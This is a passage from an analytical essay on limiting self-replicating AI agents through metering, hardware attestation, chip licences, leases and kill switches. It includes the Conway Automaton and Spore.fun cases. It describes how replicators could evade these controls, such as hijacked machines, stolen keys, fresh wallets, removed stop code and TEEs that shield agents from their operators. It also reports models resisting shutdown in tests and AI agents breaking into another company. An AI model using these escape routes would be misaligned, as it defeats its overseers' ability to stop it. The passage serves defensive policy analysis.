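Ethereum also becomes more expensive to use when it is crowded. The network adds transactions in blocks, about one every 12 seconds, and the base fee can rise by up to 12.5% from one block to the next. Ten full blocks in a row would more than triple the fee in about two minutes. Many copies competing for space would therefore raise fees for themselves, but also for everyone else.

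Gas can't directly limit an AI replicator, however, because a language model is far too large to run as a contract. An agent with an Ethereum wallet runs on an ordinary server and pays gas fees only for what it does on the ledger. It could make ten thousand copies of itself on other servers without using any gas, so limiting those copies requires metering the servers.

### When copies can earn

A balance that can only decrease firmly limits copying, but most of the designs above let programs earn money by selling things. In *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems*, a later proposal for travelling programs like Telescript's, agents buy resources from hosts and sell services to users and other agents. The hosts' revenue then goes to users, who can launch more agents with it, so the money circulates and the agents never have to run out of it.

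Suppose that each copy still costs 10 credits a day but now earns 12, and that setting up a child costs 50. The child starts with an empty balance and pays its way from its first day's income. With $p$ for the price of a child and $y$ for daily income, the time a copy needs to save up for a child is

$$T = \frac{p}{y - c} = \frac{50}{12 - 10} = 25 \text{ days}$$

The population therefore doubles every 25 days. One copy becomes 16 after 100 days and 16,384 after 350 days. The meter hasn't failed, since each copy has paid its full charge and each parent has funded its child.

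Growth stops when income no longer exceeds cost, which can happen if the host raises its price. A charge of 11 would lengthen the doubling time to 50 days, and a charge of 12 would end the growth. But the host has little reason to raise its price unprompted, because by day 350 it earns more than 160,000 credits a day from these copies.

Growth can also stop because demand for what the copies sell is limited. If people will spend at most 12,000 credits a day on it, up to 1,000 copies can earn 12 each. At 1,100 copies the average income falls to about 10.9, and saving for a child takes 55 days. At 1,200 copies each copy earns 10 and none can afford a child. The population limit is then the size of the market divided by the cost of running a copy, regardless of the starting balance.

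Even so, metering makes such a replicator much easier to fight. If its population doubles every 25 days, defenders could keep it from growing by removing just under 3% of the copies each day.

What worries me less in this example than it might in practice is the word "earn".

A meter records that a payment arrived, not how the copy got the money. If one copy makes 12 credits a day honestly and another makes 15 by fraud, the honest one might fund a child every 25 days and the fraudulent one every 10. After 100 days, there would be 16 honest copies and 1,024 fraudulent ones. A meter caps copying by programs that can't earn or steal, but among programs that can, those that bring in the most money copy fastest.

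### The Conway Automaton

Conway Research's *Automaton*, released in early 2026, is an attempt to build a replicator that funds itself from its earnings. Its maker, Sigil Wen, sums up the principle as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The open-source harness gives a language model a cryptocurrency wallet and an account with Conway Cloud, which sells servers and access to AI models without requiring a human to set up the account.

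The harness changes its behaviour as the credit balance falls:

| Tier | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses the most capable models and runs frequent background checks |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | Makes as few model calls as possible and looks for any source of revenue |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

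Only the last of these looks like technical enforcement. The code for the tiers is part of the harness, and an automaton can edit its own source code, so a copy might be able to remove the economy measures. It can't edit the balance that Conway Cloud holds. But the project's instructions also let people run an automaton on their own computer, where Conway Cloud can refuse to supply a model but can't switch off the machine.

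To reproduce, an automaton starts a new server, puts money in the child's wallet and writes the child's opening instructions. The child then has to support itself. Conway Research expects "selection pressure" to determine which family lines survive.

Each child also inherits a constitution of three laws. An automaton must never harm people, including by stealing, deceiving or breaking into other systems. It must earn its existence through honest work that others pay for voluntarily, and accept death rather than break the rule against harm. It must also never deny what it is, although it need not obey strangers. Conway Research says that automatons can't modify this file. But a locked file is only a norm, so its effect depends on the model. In a critique of the project, COAI Research likewise argues that a constitution is not alignment.

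The credit tiers make this dependence worse. An automaton has the strongest incentive to cheat when it is nearly out of credits, which is also when the harness switches it to a cheaper model and instructs it to look for "any path to revenue". The model that must then resist cheating may be less capable than the tested one, and its training may have given it different values.

Most evidence of how automatons have fared comes from Wen. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises a February 2026 interview in which he claimed that thousands of automatons were running and continually checking for software updates. Even if true, this doesn't show that they were replicating, because people could have started each one by hand. Wen was vague about which ways of making money worked, and said that successful agents had no reason to advertise their methods. He expected most to fail and a few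 to do very well.

The agents' maker said he had been loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. Agents that depend on their maker's credit cards are not supporting themselves, so they are still at the first of Qu and colleagues' four levels.

Outsiders could check some of this because each automaton registers its identity on Base, a public blockchain. Anyone can in principle trace the payments to its wallet and separate those from its creator or parent from those from strangers. Apparent strangers might be the creator's other wallets, but an automaton that had received money only from its creator would clearly not have supported itself. Neither Conway Research's description nor Wen's interview gives figures for income, lifespan or number of children, so the Automaton shows that somebody can build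 a funded-child rule into a replicator, but not that such a replicator can grow.

### Wrong prices

A meter limits the use of real resources only if its prices reflect the resources each operation uses. If an operation uses 5 credits' worth of the host's resources and the meter charges 1, a program with 1,000 credits can use 5,000 credits' worth. In September and October 2016, attackers repeatedly slowed down the Ethereum network at little expense because the gas charges for some instructions were far too low for the work they caused. Developers raised those charges in an upgrade that October.

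Metering can't limit the use of a resource it doesn't count. A KeyKOS meter that counted only processor time couldn't stop a program from filling a disk, so the system also needed space banks. Ethereum charges once for storing a contract, with no ongoing rent, so an abandoned contract can stay on the ledger indefinitely. Such a contract isn't a working copy in the sense used here, because it does nothing until someone pays to run it.

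Mispricing is the easiest failure to fix if someone runs the meter and can change its prices. Ethereum's developers needed several weeks to correct the network's prices, partly because the operators of many computers had to install new software. A single cloud company could change its prices much faster.

### Sponsors

A person who gives a replicator 100 credits a day can keep ten copies running indefinitely if each uses 10 credits a day. Wen did this on a larger scale, and the Automaton comes with a command that lets a creator add funds. Sponsors may act from curiosity, sympathy for the program or the expectation of a share of its profits. They may also be sponsors without knowing it, if an account automatically charges their credit card whenever the balance runs low. Such an account works like a KeyKOS keeper that always refills the meter, so the meter measures use without limiting it.

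Companies that sell computing could refuse an agent's payment, but some people want to remove that option. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) objects that cloud providers require payment methods designed for humans. Xu proposes that GPU owners list their machines on a blockchain, where agents would bid for them from their own wallets and contracts would automatically allocate the machines and make the payments. Agents would still have to pay for everything they used, but no employee could ask who was paying or why the number of customers had suddenly jumped from one to four hundred.

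Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues for "bounded autonomy", in which an agent can spend money only within a mandate from an accountable person or institution. For example, its wallet could pay only approved suppliers. This would restore something like the Telescript permit that withheld the right to create other agents, because a program with plenty of money could still be unable to pay for a copy of itself. The restriction would work only if the program could not use any other wallet. Gong notes that conventional banks check a customer's identity before opening an account, whereas blockchain finance already lets software-controlled wallets trade without such a check. A replicator that can create a new wallet can receive its income there and avoid the restrictions on the old one.

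### Stolen accounts and stolen machines

A meter charges the account's owner, so if a replicator steals the key to a company's cloud account, the company pays and its balance limits the copying instead of the replicator's. At 10 credits per copy-day, a key with a spending limit of 5,000 credits would buy 500 copy-days. If the cloud provider bills at the end of the month and sets no limit, the copies can run until somebody notices. Prepaid balances and a cap on each key therefore help even against thieves, because they limit what any one theft can yield.

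Hijacking the machine itself is worse, because its use may not be metered. A copy on a hijacked server or TV box uses the owner's electricity and pays nothing, so its cost $c$ is zero and $B/c$ sets no limit. The copies in Palisade's replication tests ran on machines that the models had broken into, so a balance of zero wouldn't have stopped them.

A replicator can also rent some machines and steal others. If it rents one in ten, 1,000 credits pay for 1,000 copy-days instead of 100. It may need to rent only the machines that are hard to steal, such as those with large GPUs. Harness copies are an exception because they have to buy model calls even when their hosts are free. Charging weight-based replicators on stolen machines would require a mechanism in the machine itself, such as a chip that runs only with a current licence.

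## What hardware attestation can and cannot guarantee

If a chip is to run only with a current licence, the issuer has to know that the licence request comes from a genuine chip and which software that chip is running. The issuer can't rely on the software's own report, because an altered program can send the same message as the original. In remote attestation, the processor signs a statement about the software it has loaded, using a key that the software can't read.

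An attestation statement usually describes a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A hospital can use a TEE to process patient records on a cloud company's computers without revealing the records to the company.

### A challenge and a signed reply

The verifier is whoever wants to know what a distant machine is running. Details differ between chipmakers, but the exchange goes roughly like this:

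1. In the factory, the maker fixes a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the secret key can produce one.
2. When software loads into the TEE, the processor computes its hash $m$, a short number that comes out different if anyone has changed even one character.
3. The program in the TEE creates a second pair of keys for this conversation. It keeps the secret half and hands over the public half, $k$.
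4. The verifier sends a challenge $n$, a random number it has never used before.
5. The chip signs all three numbers together:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(m, n, k)$$

6. The verifier checks that the signature matches a key the maker has certified and not withdrawn, that $n$ is the number it has just sent, and that $m$ is on its list of approved software.
7. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts a secret with $k$ and sends it, or lets the machine onto a network. Only the program in that TEE can decrypt the secret.

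The challenge keeps a machine from saving a good reply, loading other software and then sending the saved reply again. Signing $k$ ties the secret to the TEE that answered, so the machine's operator can't let the TEE answer and then collect the secret outside it.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of forging an attestation certificate at "negligibly small" under standard cryptographic assumptions. But the verifier also has to trust that the key has stayed in the chip, and that the chip's maker hasn't certified a key for a chip that doesn't exist. In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that defeated trusted execution environments from major chipmakers. The makers replied that they don't claim these products can withstand someone with physical access to the machine. A replicator may run on a machine owned by someone who wants it to spread,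 and that owner has physical access.

### Withholding keys, weights and peers

Attestation doesn't stop anything by itself. It becomes a limit when somebody withholds something useful from machines that can't give the right reply.

Suppose a company runs an agent on 20 servers with TEEs. It stores the agent's logins and model weights in encrypted form, and its verifier releases the decryption keys only to approved software. The agent then copies its files to a 21st server. If that server has no TEE, it can't answer the verifier's challenge. If it has one but somebody has altered the harness, the hash isn't on the approved list. Either way, the new copy can't decrypt its weights or logins, and the original 20 servers, which require the same attestation from each other, won't connect to it.

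If software is limited to 20 servers, an unaltered copy in a TEE on a 21st would still pass attestation, because a hash identifies the software but not how many machines are running it. To enforce the limit, the verifier must also keep a list of the 20 approved chips or count the keys it has issued. If it counts keys, it also needs a way to detect when a copy has stopped running, which is a reason to make each key expire.

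The agent must also be unable to pass the secrets on. If the language model can read a login, it can send it to a copy of itself on any machine, with or without a TEE. The approved harness therefore has to hold the secrets and use them on the model's behalf.

This arrangement suits closed models, whose makers have something to withhold. It doesn't suit open-weight models such as Qwen.

Even the simpler commercial uses of attestation are not yet common. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed May 2026 documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to see which controls on running models were already on sale. Google and Amazon rent out machines with TEEs, but none of the four companies let customers check that a model's answer came from such a machine. Ansari expects this check to take two to three years to arrive and attributes the delay to product decisions, since the technology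 exists. He also rated the mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, from ordinary users to states that run the model themselves, and judged it adequate against two and partly adequate against six.

### What a valid reply leaves open

A valid reply shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular file, but someone still has to decide whether to approve that file. The model that wrote exploitable code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024 has a stable hash, so a verifier who approved it before anyone noticed the behavior would keep approving it.

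The hash also covers only what the machine loaded at the start. An agent's behaviour depends heavily on what it reads later, and many harnesses let the model write and run new code. A self-replicating prompt can therefore pass through a thousand agents without changing their attestations, because the measured software stays the same. Allen and colleagues describe a related gap for data. A trusted computer can show that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

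*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents ran in TEEs, traded cryptocurrency and posted on X. Each agent stored every reply it received and drew on that memory for later posts. People discovered that if they repeated an insult often enough, the agent began to repeat it too. The TEE prevented the machine's operator from accessing the agent's memory, but anyone with an X account could add to it by replying.

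Two of the agents, Adam and Eve, had identical code. After they had spent about two weeks gaining separate experience, a developer proposed that the public help design their offspring. Adam rejected the idea and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' memories. I'm cautious about that explanation because language models often answer the same question differently by chance, and this was only one pair of agents. Whether memory or chance caused the difference, a verifier that checked only the hash of their code couldn't have distinguished Adam from Eve.

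Finally, a verifier can deny access only to resources it controls. A copy with open weights and a hijacked server never needs to contact a verifier, so it can run whether or not its hash is on a verifier's list.

### Building the check into the chip

Several proposals aim to close that last gap with chips that can disable themselves. *How to not build AGI* describes some of them. It is a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues for stopping the development of superintelligence. The chapter notes that most modern phones already accept only approved operating systems and can be disabled if stolen, and it calls for similar features in AI chips.

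One proposal is a licence that permits a chip to do a fixed amount of computing, after which the chip needs new permission from a regulator. A data-centre GPU performs very roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, so a licence for $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations lasts an hour at full speed. The limit still applies if somebody steals the machine. A copy of the software on a hijacked server would use up the owner's licence, and it would stop within the hour if the regulator declined to renew. However, the regulator would first have to find out that the copy was there, and refusing renewal would also stop the owner's legitimate work on that chip.

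An allow-list of connections lets each chip exchange data only with certain other chips. If the largest permitted group is 8 chips, a model that needs 16 can't run. Smaller models still can, including the largest one in Palisade's tests, which fits on one or two recent data-centre GPUs. The list also wouldn't stop the weights from being sent to another machine, unless it covered the server's ordinary network connection too.

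Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would support many such rules with one device. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Ordinary attestation describes what a machine has loaded, whereas this processor would also provide checkable guarantees about what the chip will do in future. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, a report for the British research funder ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) asked what rival states would need to trust such a device.

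Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security designs to fall short, because chip companies hurry to release products and their customers can't easily judge how secure a chip is. States might also suspect each other of hiding weaknesses in the design. One remedy is to send everything through two guarantee processors, each built by a different bloc, and to lock the device if their outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. An international body would also have to keep a register of chip factories, chips and data centres, so that nobody could secretly fill an unregistered building with chips that lack the device.

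Any mechanism for controlling chips remotely is also a target for attackers. Aarne and Petrie mention that a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in access for the government. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it. This history is a fair reason to want the design open to outside experts before anyone puts it in millions of chips, though it doesn't show that every such mechanism must fail.

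### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

In late 2026, governments and chipmakers were pursuing the narrower goal of proving where a chip is. Their motive was to stop chip smuggling to China, and self-replicating software was hardly a factor.

A location check can use the same signed reply as attestation, with a stopwatch added. A server at a known place sends a challenge and measures the time $t$ until the chip's answer arrives. Since nothing travels faster than light, whose speed is $v$, the chip's distance $d$ satisfies

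$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies after one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server that queried it. A chip can seem farther away by delaying its reply, but it can't seem nearer as long as its key stays on the chip. Real networks add delays, which make the estimate less precise. Developers have demonstrated this way of locating chips on Nvidia's H100 (Dorsey, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, 2026). *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best.

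Locating hardware to within twenty miles is usually enough to tell which country it is in. That is nearly useless against a replicator, which can run in an approved data centre in an approved country and pass every check.

The Chip Security Act would make some of this American law. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several acceptable methods, including on-site audits, certifications by American companies and the timed location check. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), a House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, in a version that did not require companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch.

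The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass the package.

Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it probably won't give anyone a way to stop a copy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the act can't be interpreted as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause addresses an objection from Nvidia, which had campaigned against kill switches. The act also wouldn't require expiring licences, the only mechanism discussed here that could stop a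 copy on a stolen machine.

On 30 November 2026, before the law required it, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must install its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server reads data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia. On newer chips it can also attest that the parts are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration. Because this checks only the equipment, a server that passes may be running any software. TecnoAndroid also notes that knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it. Nvidia gave no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who refuse.

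### When the TEE protects the replicator

The same hardware can protect a program from people who might want to limit it. A TEE prevents the machine's owner from reading or changing what is inside, whether that is a hospital's records or an autonomous agent. If an agent creates the keys to its cryptocurrency wallet inside a TEE, and its code has no function for exporting the keys or accepting changes, then neither the machine's owner nor the agent's maker can take the money or rewrite the agent.

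Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out machines with TEEs, built Spore.fun on this idea and launched it in December 2024. One of its rules was "AI must be created only by AI". Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token and used the proceeds to pay Phala for computing. If the token's market value reached $500,000, the agent created children with slightly altered settings. If it missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to destroy itself.

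Hu and Rong count 13 descendants over four generations, in groups of two, six, four and one, but on 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Trading bots had wiped out one generation by buying up the newborn agents' tokens at launch, and the human developers then wrote defences for the next ones. Because the agents needed this help from their developers, they were still some way from independence.

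The developers could also end any agent at will with a kill switch. X limited how much the agents could post, required a phone number for automated accounts and could suspend them. For this reason Hu and Rong call the agents' sovereignty provisional.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) proposes an agent that nobody could override, which would carry out a dead person's wishes indefinitely from inside a TEE. It would spend no more than the income from its endowment, so metered charges would never exhaust its balance. The project is a speculative design, and its website only simulates such agents. But the paper presents Spore.fun as evidence that agents can already run without any human being able to stop them, which is hard to reconcile with the kill switch that Hu and Rong documented a year earlier.

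A trusted execution environment (TEE) can't make an agent unstoppable. Allen and colleagues separate three things a trusted computer may do for a program: keep it secret, keep it unaltered, and keep it available. A TEE does only the first two, so the operator can't read or change the program but can still unplug the machine. To survive that, an agent needs another host that will run it. Hu and Long point to markets where anyone, including a program, can rent computing power with cryptocurrency and without an account.

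Attestation would help a self-replicating agent move safely. The parent can act as the verifier and hand over its wallet and memory only to a trusted execution environment (TEE) that has loaded the child's exact code. Attestation would also expose fake copies, like those the Morris worm's author seems to have feared, because a fake would have the wrong hash.

Whom the hardware serves therefore depends on choices that people make before the program starts:

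| | An agent that a company wants to limit | An agent designed to be unstoppable |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the approved hashes | The company | The agent or its maker |
| What a valid reply unlocks | The company's logins and weights | The parent's wallet and memory |
| Who can change the code | The company | Nobody, or only the agent |
| Who can unplug the machine | Its operator | Its operator |

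The approved code can include an instruction to stop when a named person or institution sends a signed order. In a TEE this becomes a strong safeguard, because anyone who removes the instruction changes the hash. A company that rents out TEEs could accept only programs whose hashes an auditor has linked to such an instruction, and it wouldn't have to look at the customer's data. It would lose customers who don't want an auditor to see their code, though, and a rival that didn't require an audit could take them. If the company does nothing, TEEs make defense harder, because defenders can't scan the inside of a TEE for a known replicator as they would scan an ordinary disk.

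### Old chips and consumer devices

Attestation that relies on a secret key added in the factory cannot cover chips made without one. If every new data-centre chip had a licence mechanism from next year, and owners replaced a fifth of their chips each year, about half of the chips in use would still lack the mechanism after three years, and about a tenth after ten. The replaced chips might also stay in use, since owners can sell them to somebody who monitors them less closely.

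Fleet Intelligence has the same problem on a smaller scale. According to TecnoAndroid, it works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers cryptographic attestation only for the last two. Ansari notes that Nvidia documents a TEE mode for the H100, a Hopper chip, so part of this gap may come from the software. Nvidia's A100, a widely used data-centre chip from 2020, belongs to an older generation that isn't on the list. The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs in November 2026, but judging how complete that coverage was would require knowing how many GPUs it didn't cover.

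Most of these plans deliberately exclude consumer devices. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs, and they accept that people would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power. That is reasonable for their purpose of governing the most powerful models, but a replicator can run on the hardware they leave out. Zhou and Freeman ran a language model on TV boxes, which are far below the threshold of any scheme described here.

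Even high coverage can leave a replicator with many hosts. If it could use a million machines and 90% of them enforced a licence, 100,000 would still be available. If it tried machines at random, nine attempts in ten would fail, which would slow its spread. If it could recognise the enforcing machines in advance, it would spread as fast as before until it ran short of non-enforcing ones.

Service providers, rather than hosts, could check attestation. A model company could require it with every request, which would block a harness-based copy running on an old TV box. The requirement would also block every customer with an old computer, and it would not stop a copy that carries its own weights, because that copy would never send the company a request.

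## Shutting down a program that has many copies

An operating system keeps a list of the programs running on its machine, and an administrator can end any of them whether or not the program cooperates. Shutting down a program with many copies takes more work because somebody has to find every copy, get access to the machine it runs on, have the authority to stop it, and keep it from starting again.

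How hard it is to shut down a program that has many copies depends mainly on who controls the machines they run on. A process is one running program on one machine. An operator's fleet is all the copies the operator runs on machines it owns or rents. Copies that have broken into other people's machines have no common operator.

| | One process | An operator's fleet | Copies on other people's machines |
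|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The operating system lists it | Logs and billing records, if they are complete | Outside signs, such as unusual network traffic |
| Reaching | A command on the machine | The cloud company's controls | Separate action by thousands of owners or their internet providers |
| Authority | The machine's administrator | The operator | Divided among owners, companies and governments |
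| No restart | Turn off whatever relaunches the program | Also cancel its logins and delete its stored files | Also repair each host, or the replicator can break in again |

A stopped copy can restart even on a single machine. Many servers run a supervisor, a program that relaunches anything that stops, so that services recover from crashes. If an administrator ends a copy but forgets the supervisor, the copy may return within seconds. The off switch should also be somewhere the model can't reach, because some models have resisted shutdown in fictional test scenarios, as PC Gamer's *Top AI firm finds that AIs will choose to merrily asphyxiate humans* reported.

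### The Xerox PARC worm

The first well-documented case of a runaway replicator was an accident at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 Alto computers shared a network and many sat idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments there with programs that ran on several idle machines at once. Each copy, called a segment, kept a list of the others. If a segment stopped responding, the others treated it as failed and searched for a replacement machine.

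A worm segment checked whether a machine was idle and, if so, sent it a request to restart and load the worm. The worm could spread only because idle machines were set up to accept such requests, since nobody could force an Alto to restart over the network.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test. By morning dozens of machines had crashed, and when someone restarted one, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted while moving between machines, so that each new segment crashed as it started. The worm was still short of segments, so the surviving ones kept trying to start more. The building was large, nobody knew which machines held live segments, and some of the machines were in locked rooms.

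The researchers had built in an emergency stop. They used a separate program to send a message over the network that stopped every worm, but 100 dead machines remained around the building.

The message stopped the copies without anyone having to find them, because the researchers ran the network and could send it to every machine. But it worked only if each segment ran the code that responded to it, which makes the emergency stop a norm. The corruption had apparently damaged the start-up code and spared the stop code. If it had damaged the stop code instead, somebody would have had to find the keys to the locked rooms to reach the machines inside. Someone who wants a replicator to survive can leave the stop code out.

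Shoch and Hupp later added a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down a worm that grew past set limits. They also programmed each segment to destroy itself if it kept failing to receive reports from the others, on the assumption that the fault was its own. After the initial test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

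They describe another failure that could keep a stop message from reaching every copy. If a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable and someone disconnects the equipment in the middle, each segment treats the other as lost and replaces it, so one worm becomes two. A stop message sent from one end during the break would miss the worm at the other end, which would keep running after the cable was repaired.

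### Stop commands and leases

A program controlled by a stop command runs until it receives the command, while a program under a *lease* stops when its permission to run expires, unless an outside party renews it.

Stop commands and leases have different results when messages get lost. Suppose a replicator has 1,000 copies and a stop command reaches all but ten of them. If those ten double every three days, there will be 1,000 again after about 20 days. If every copy had instead needed a lease to keep running, the ten that lost contact would have stopped when their leases expired.

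The self-destruct rule in the Xerox worm resembled a lease, but each segment applied it to itself, so a corrupted or altered segment could have kept running. An enforced lease has to cover something the copy needs and can't renew itself, such as a login, a rented machine or a chip's licence to run. Logins are the easiest place to start, since cloud services already offer credentials that expire after a set time. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends such credentials so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity".

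The length of the lease determines how quickly a refusal to renew takes effect. With a one-hour lease, a copy can run for up to an hour after the issuer decides to stop renewing it. But if the renewal service breaks down for three hours, every legitimate copy stops too. If copies renew a 24-hour lease every hour, they would survive a breakdown of up to 23 hours, but an unwanted copy could keep running for about a day. An operator can use both a stop command, for speed, and a lease, to stop the copies that the command misses.

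Leases also help an operator count copies. If an operator started 50 agents and 80 apply for renewal, 30 are unaccounted for. This works only if each copy needs its own lease, because copies that share one login may look like a single busy customer. If the issuer approves every renewal automatically, the lease never stops anything, so somebody still has to notice a problem and refuse.

### Stopping copies in a company's own fleet

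A company that runs its own fleet can reach the copies and has the authority to shut them down, but finding the relevant activity can still be difficult, even with complete records. Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity incidents in July 2026 after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August it found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic was looking for security incidents, not copies, but a company looking for unauthorised copies would also have to decide which records to check.

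After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI sent members of Congress a letter on 2 September 2026 that described its plans for responding to alarms, according to Digital Trends. Automated alerts page researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity after a particularly severe warning unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI eventually wants its monitoring systems to shut down activity automatically when they detect a serious enough problem.

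The 30-minute rule shares an advantage with a lease, since the activity stops unless someone shows that it's harmless. Whether 30 minutes is fast enough depends on how quickly the software replicates. In Palisade's demonstration across four countries, the model reached roughly one new machine an hour, so a pause within 30 minutes of the first copy would have come in time. A replicator that doubled every ten minutes would have eight times as many copies by then. The 30 minutes also start at the alarm, which may come long after the first copy.

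Automatic shutdown would remove this delay but would make false alarms more disruptive. If a system checked a million sessions a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would interrupt 100 harmless sessions every day. Staff could make the alarm less sensitive, but it would then miss more real cases.

A company also has to decide what its kill switch turns off. SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents* reports that experts advise covering the whole AI system, not only the model. This is especially important for a replicator that consists of a harness, because it can move to another company's model if it still has its server, logins and money.

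Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert suggests in IT Brew that businesses list all their agents, divide them into small groups, and give each group its own identity in the cloud provider's system. An administrator can then withdraw one group's access while the others keep working. Sherlock would also send agents' requests through a gateway that looks for sudden spikes, unusually large data transfers or repeated refusals. Nvidia's Sentry, a hardware-level product launched on 28 September 2026, aims to monitor agents and quarantine those that go outside their boundaries. Both the gateway and Sentry can help only on systems where somebody has installed them.

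### Finding copies on other people's machines

Outside a fleet, nobody has a list of hosts. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked whether investigators could find uncontrolled AI systems from public and commercially available information. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and nuclear non-proliferation, and listed 12 kinds of trace. These are some of the traces that bear on replication:

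| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections, or replication across servers | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
| Habits of an agent's infrastructure, such as its usual cloud provider | Medium | Medium |
| Activity that never pauses as a person would | Medium | Low, because it's easy to imitate |

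Regulatory access matters so much because cloud companies and model providers hold the most useful records. An outside investigator may see that a new server has appeared, while the cloud company can see who pays for it and which other servers that customer rents.

Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to model providers the most reliable place to look, because the most capable agents have to send every step of their reasoning through a few cloud companies. This is a good argument about harness copies, but it doesn't apply to replicators that carry their own weights. The researchers acknowledge that outsiders can see less as an agent moves from the cloud to local machines. Their ratings are also judgements, since they knew of no confirmed case of loss of control to test them against.

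Researchers can find conventional worms by monitoring blocks of unused internet addresses. A worm that looks for victims at random eventually contacts some of these addresses, and the contact is suspicious because no legitimate service is there. Researchers also set up honeypots, decoy machines that imitate vulnerable devices. Both methods have provided good data on Mirai. They work less well against a replicator that makes few attempts to spread, because it is less likely to contact an unused address or a decoy.

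### Removal against growth

Defenders rarely remove every copy at once, so the outcome depends on the race between copying and removal that Qu and colleagues described. The simplest model of that race is

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = (b - d)N$$

Here $N$ is the number of working copies, $b$ is the rate at which each copy produces new ones, and $d$ is the rate at which defenders or ordinary accidents remove them. Starting from $N_0$ copies, the number after time $t$ is

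$$N(t) = N_0\, e^{(b-d)t}$$

Without any removal, the population doubles in a time $T = \ln 2 / b$. A doubling time of three days therefore means that $b$ is about 0.231 a day. To hold the population level, defenders must remove this share of the copies each day:

$$1 - e^{-b} = 1 - 2^{-1/3} \approx 21\%$$

Suppose there are 10,000 copies, which would double about every three days if left alone, and defenders remove 30% a day. The population then halves about every five and a half days, and about 230 copies remain after 30 days. If the defenders stop then because the problem seems nearly solved, the replicator is back to 10,000 copies in about 16 days. Getting below one copy would take about 73 days of removal from the start.

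Slowing the spread helps as much as speeding up removal. NDTV reported that Zhou and Freeman want manufacturers to ship devices with more secure settings, and that they note default passwords no longer comply with UK rules for connected devices. If better passwords halved how fast a replicator found new hosts, a three-day doubling time would become six days, and defenders would then need to remove only 11% of the copies a day.

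The equation assumes that defenders can always remove the same share of the copies, however many there are. In practice their capacity is limited. If they can clean at most 1,000 hosts a day, they can stop a replicator that doubles every three days from growing only while it has fewer than about 4,300 copies. Above that number, it adds more than 1,000 copies a day, which is faster than they can remove them. The equation also leaves out the supply of vulnerable hosts, and growth would slow as the replicator used them up.

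### The Mirai clean-up

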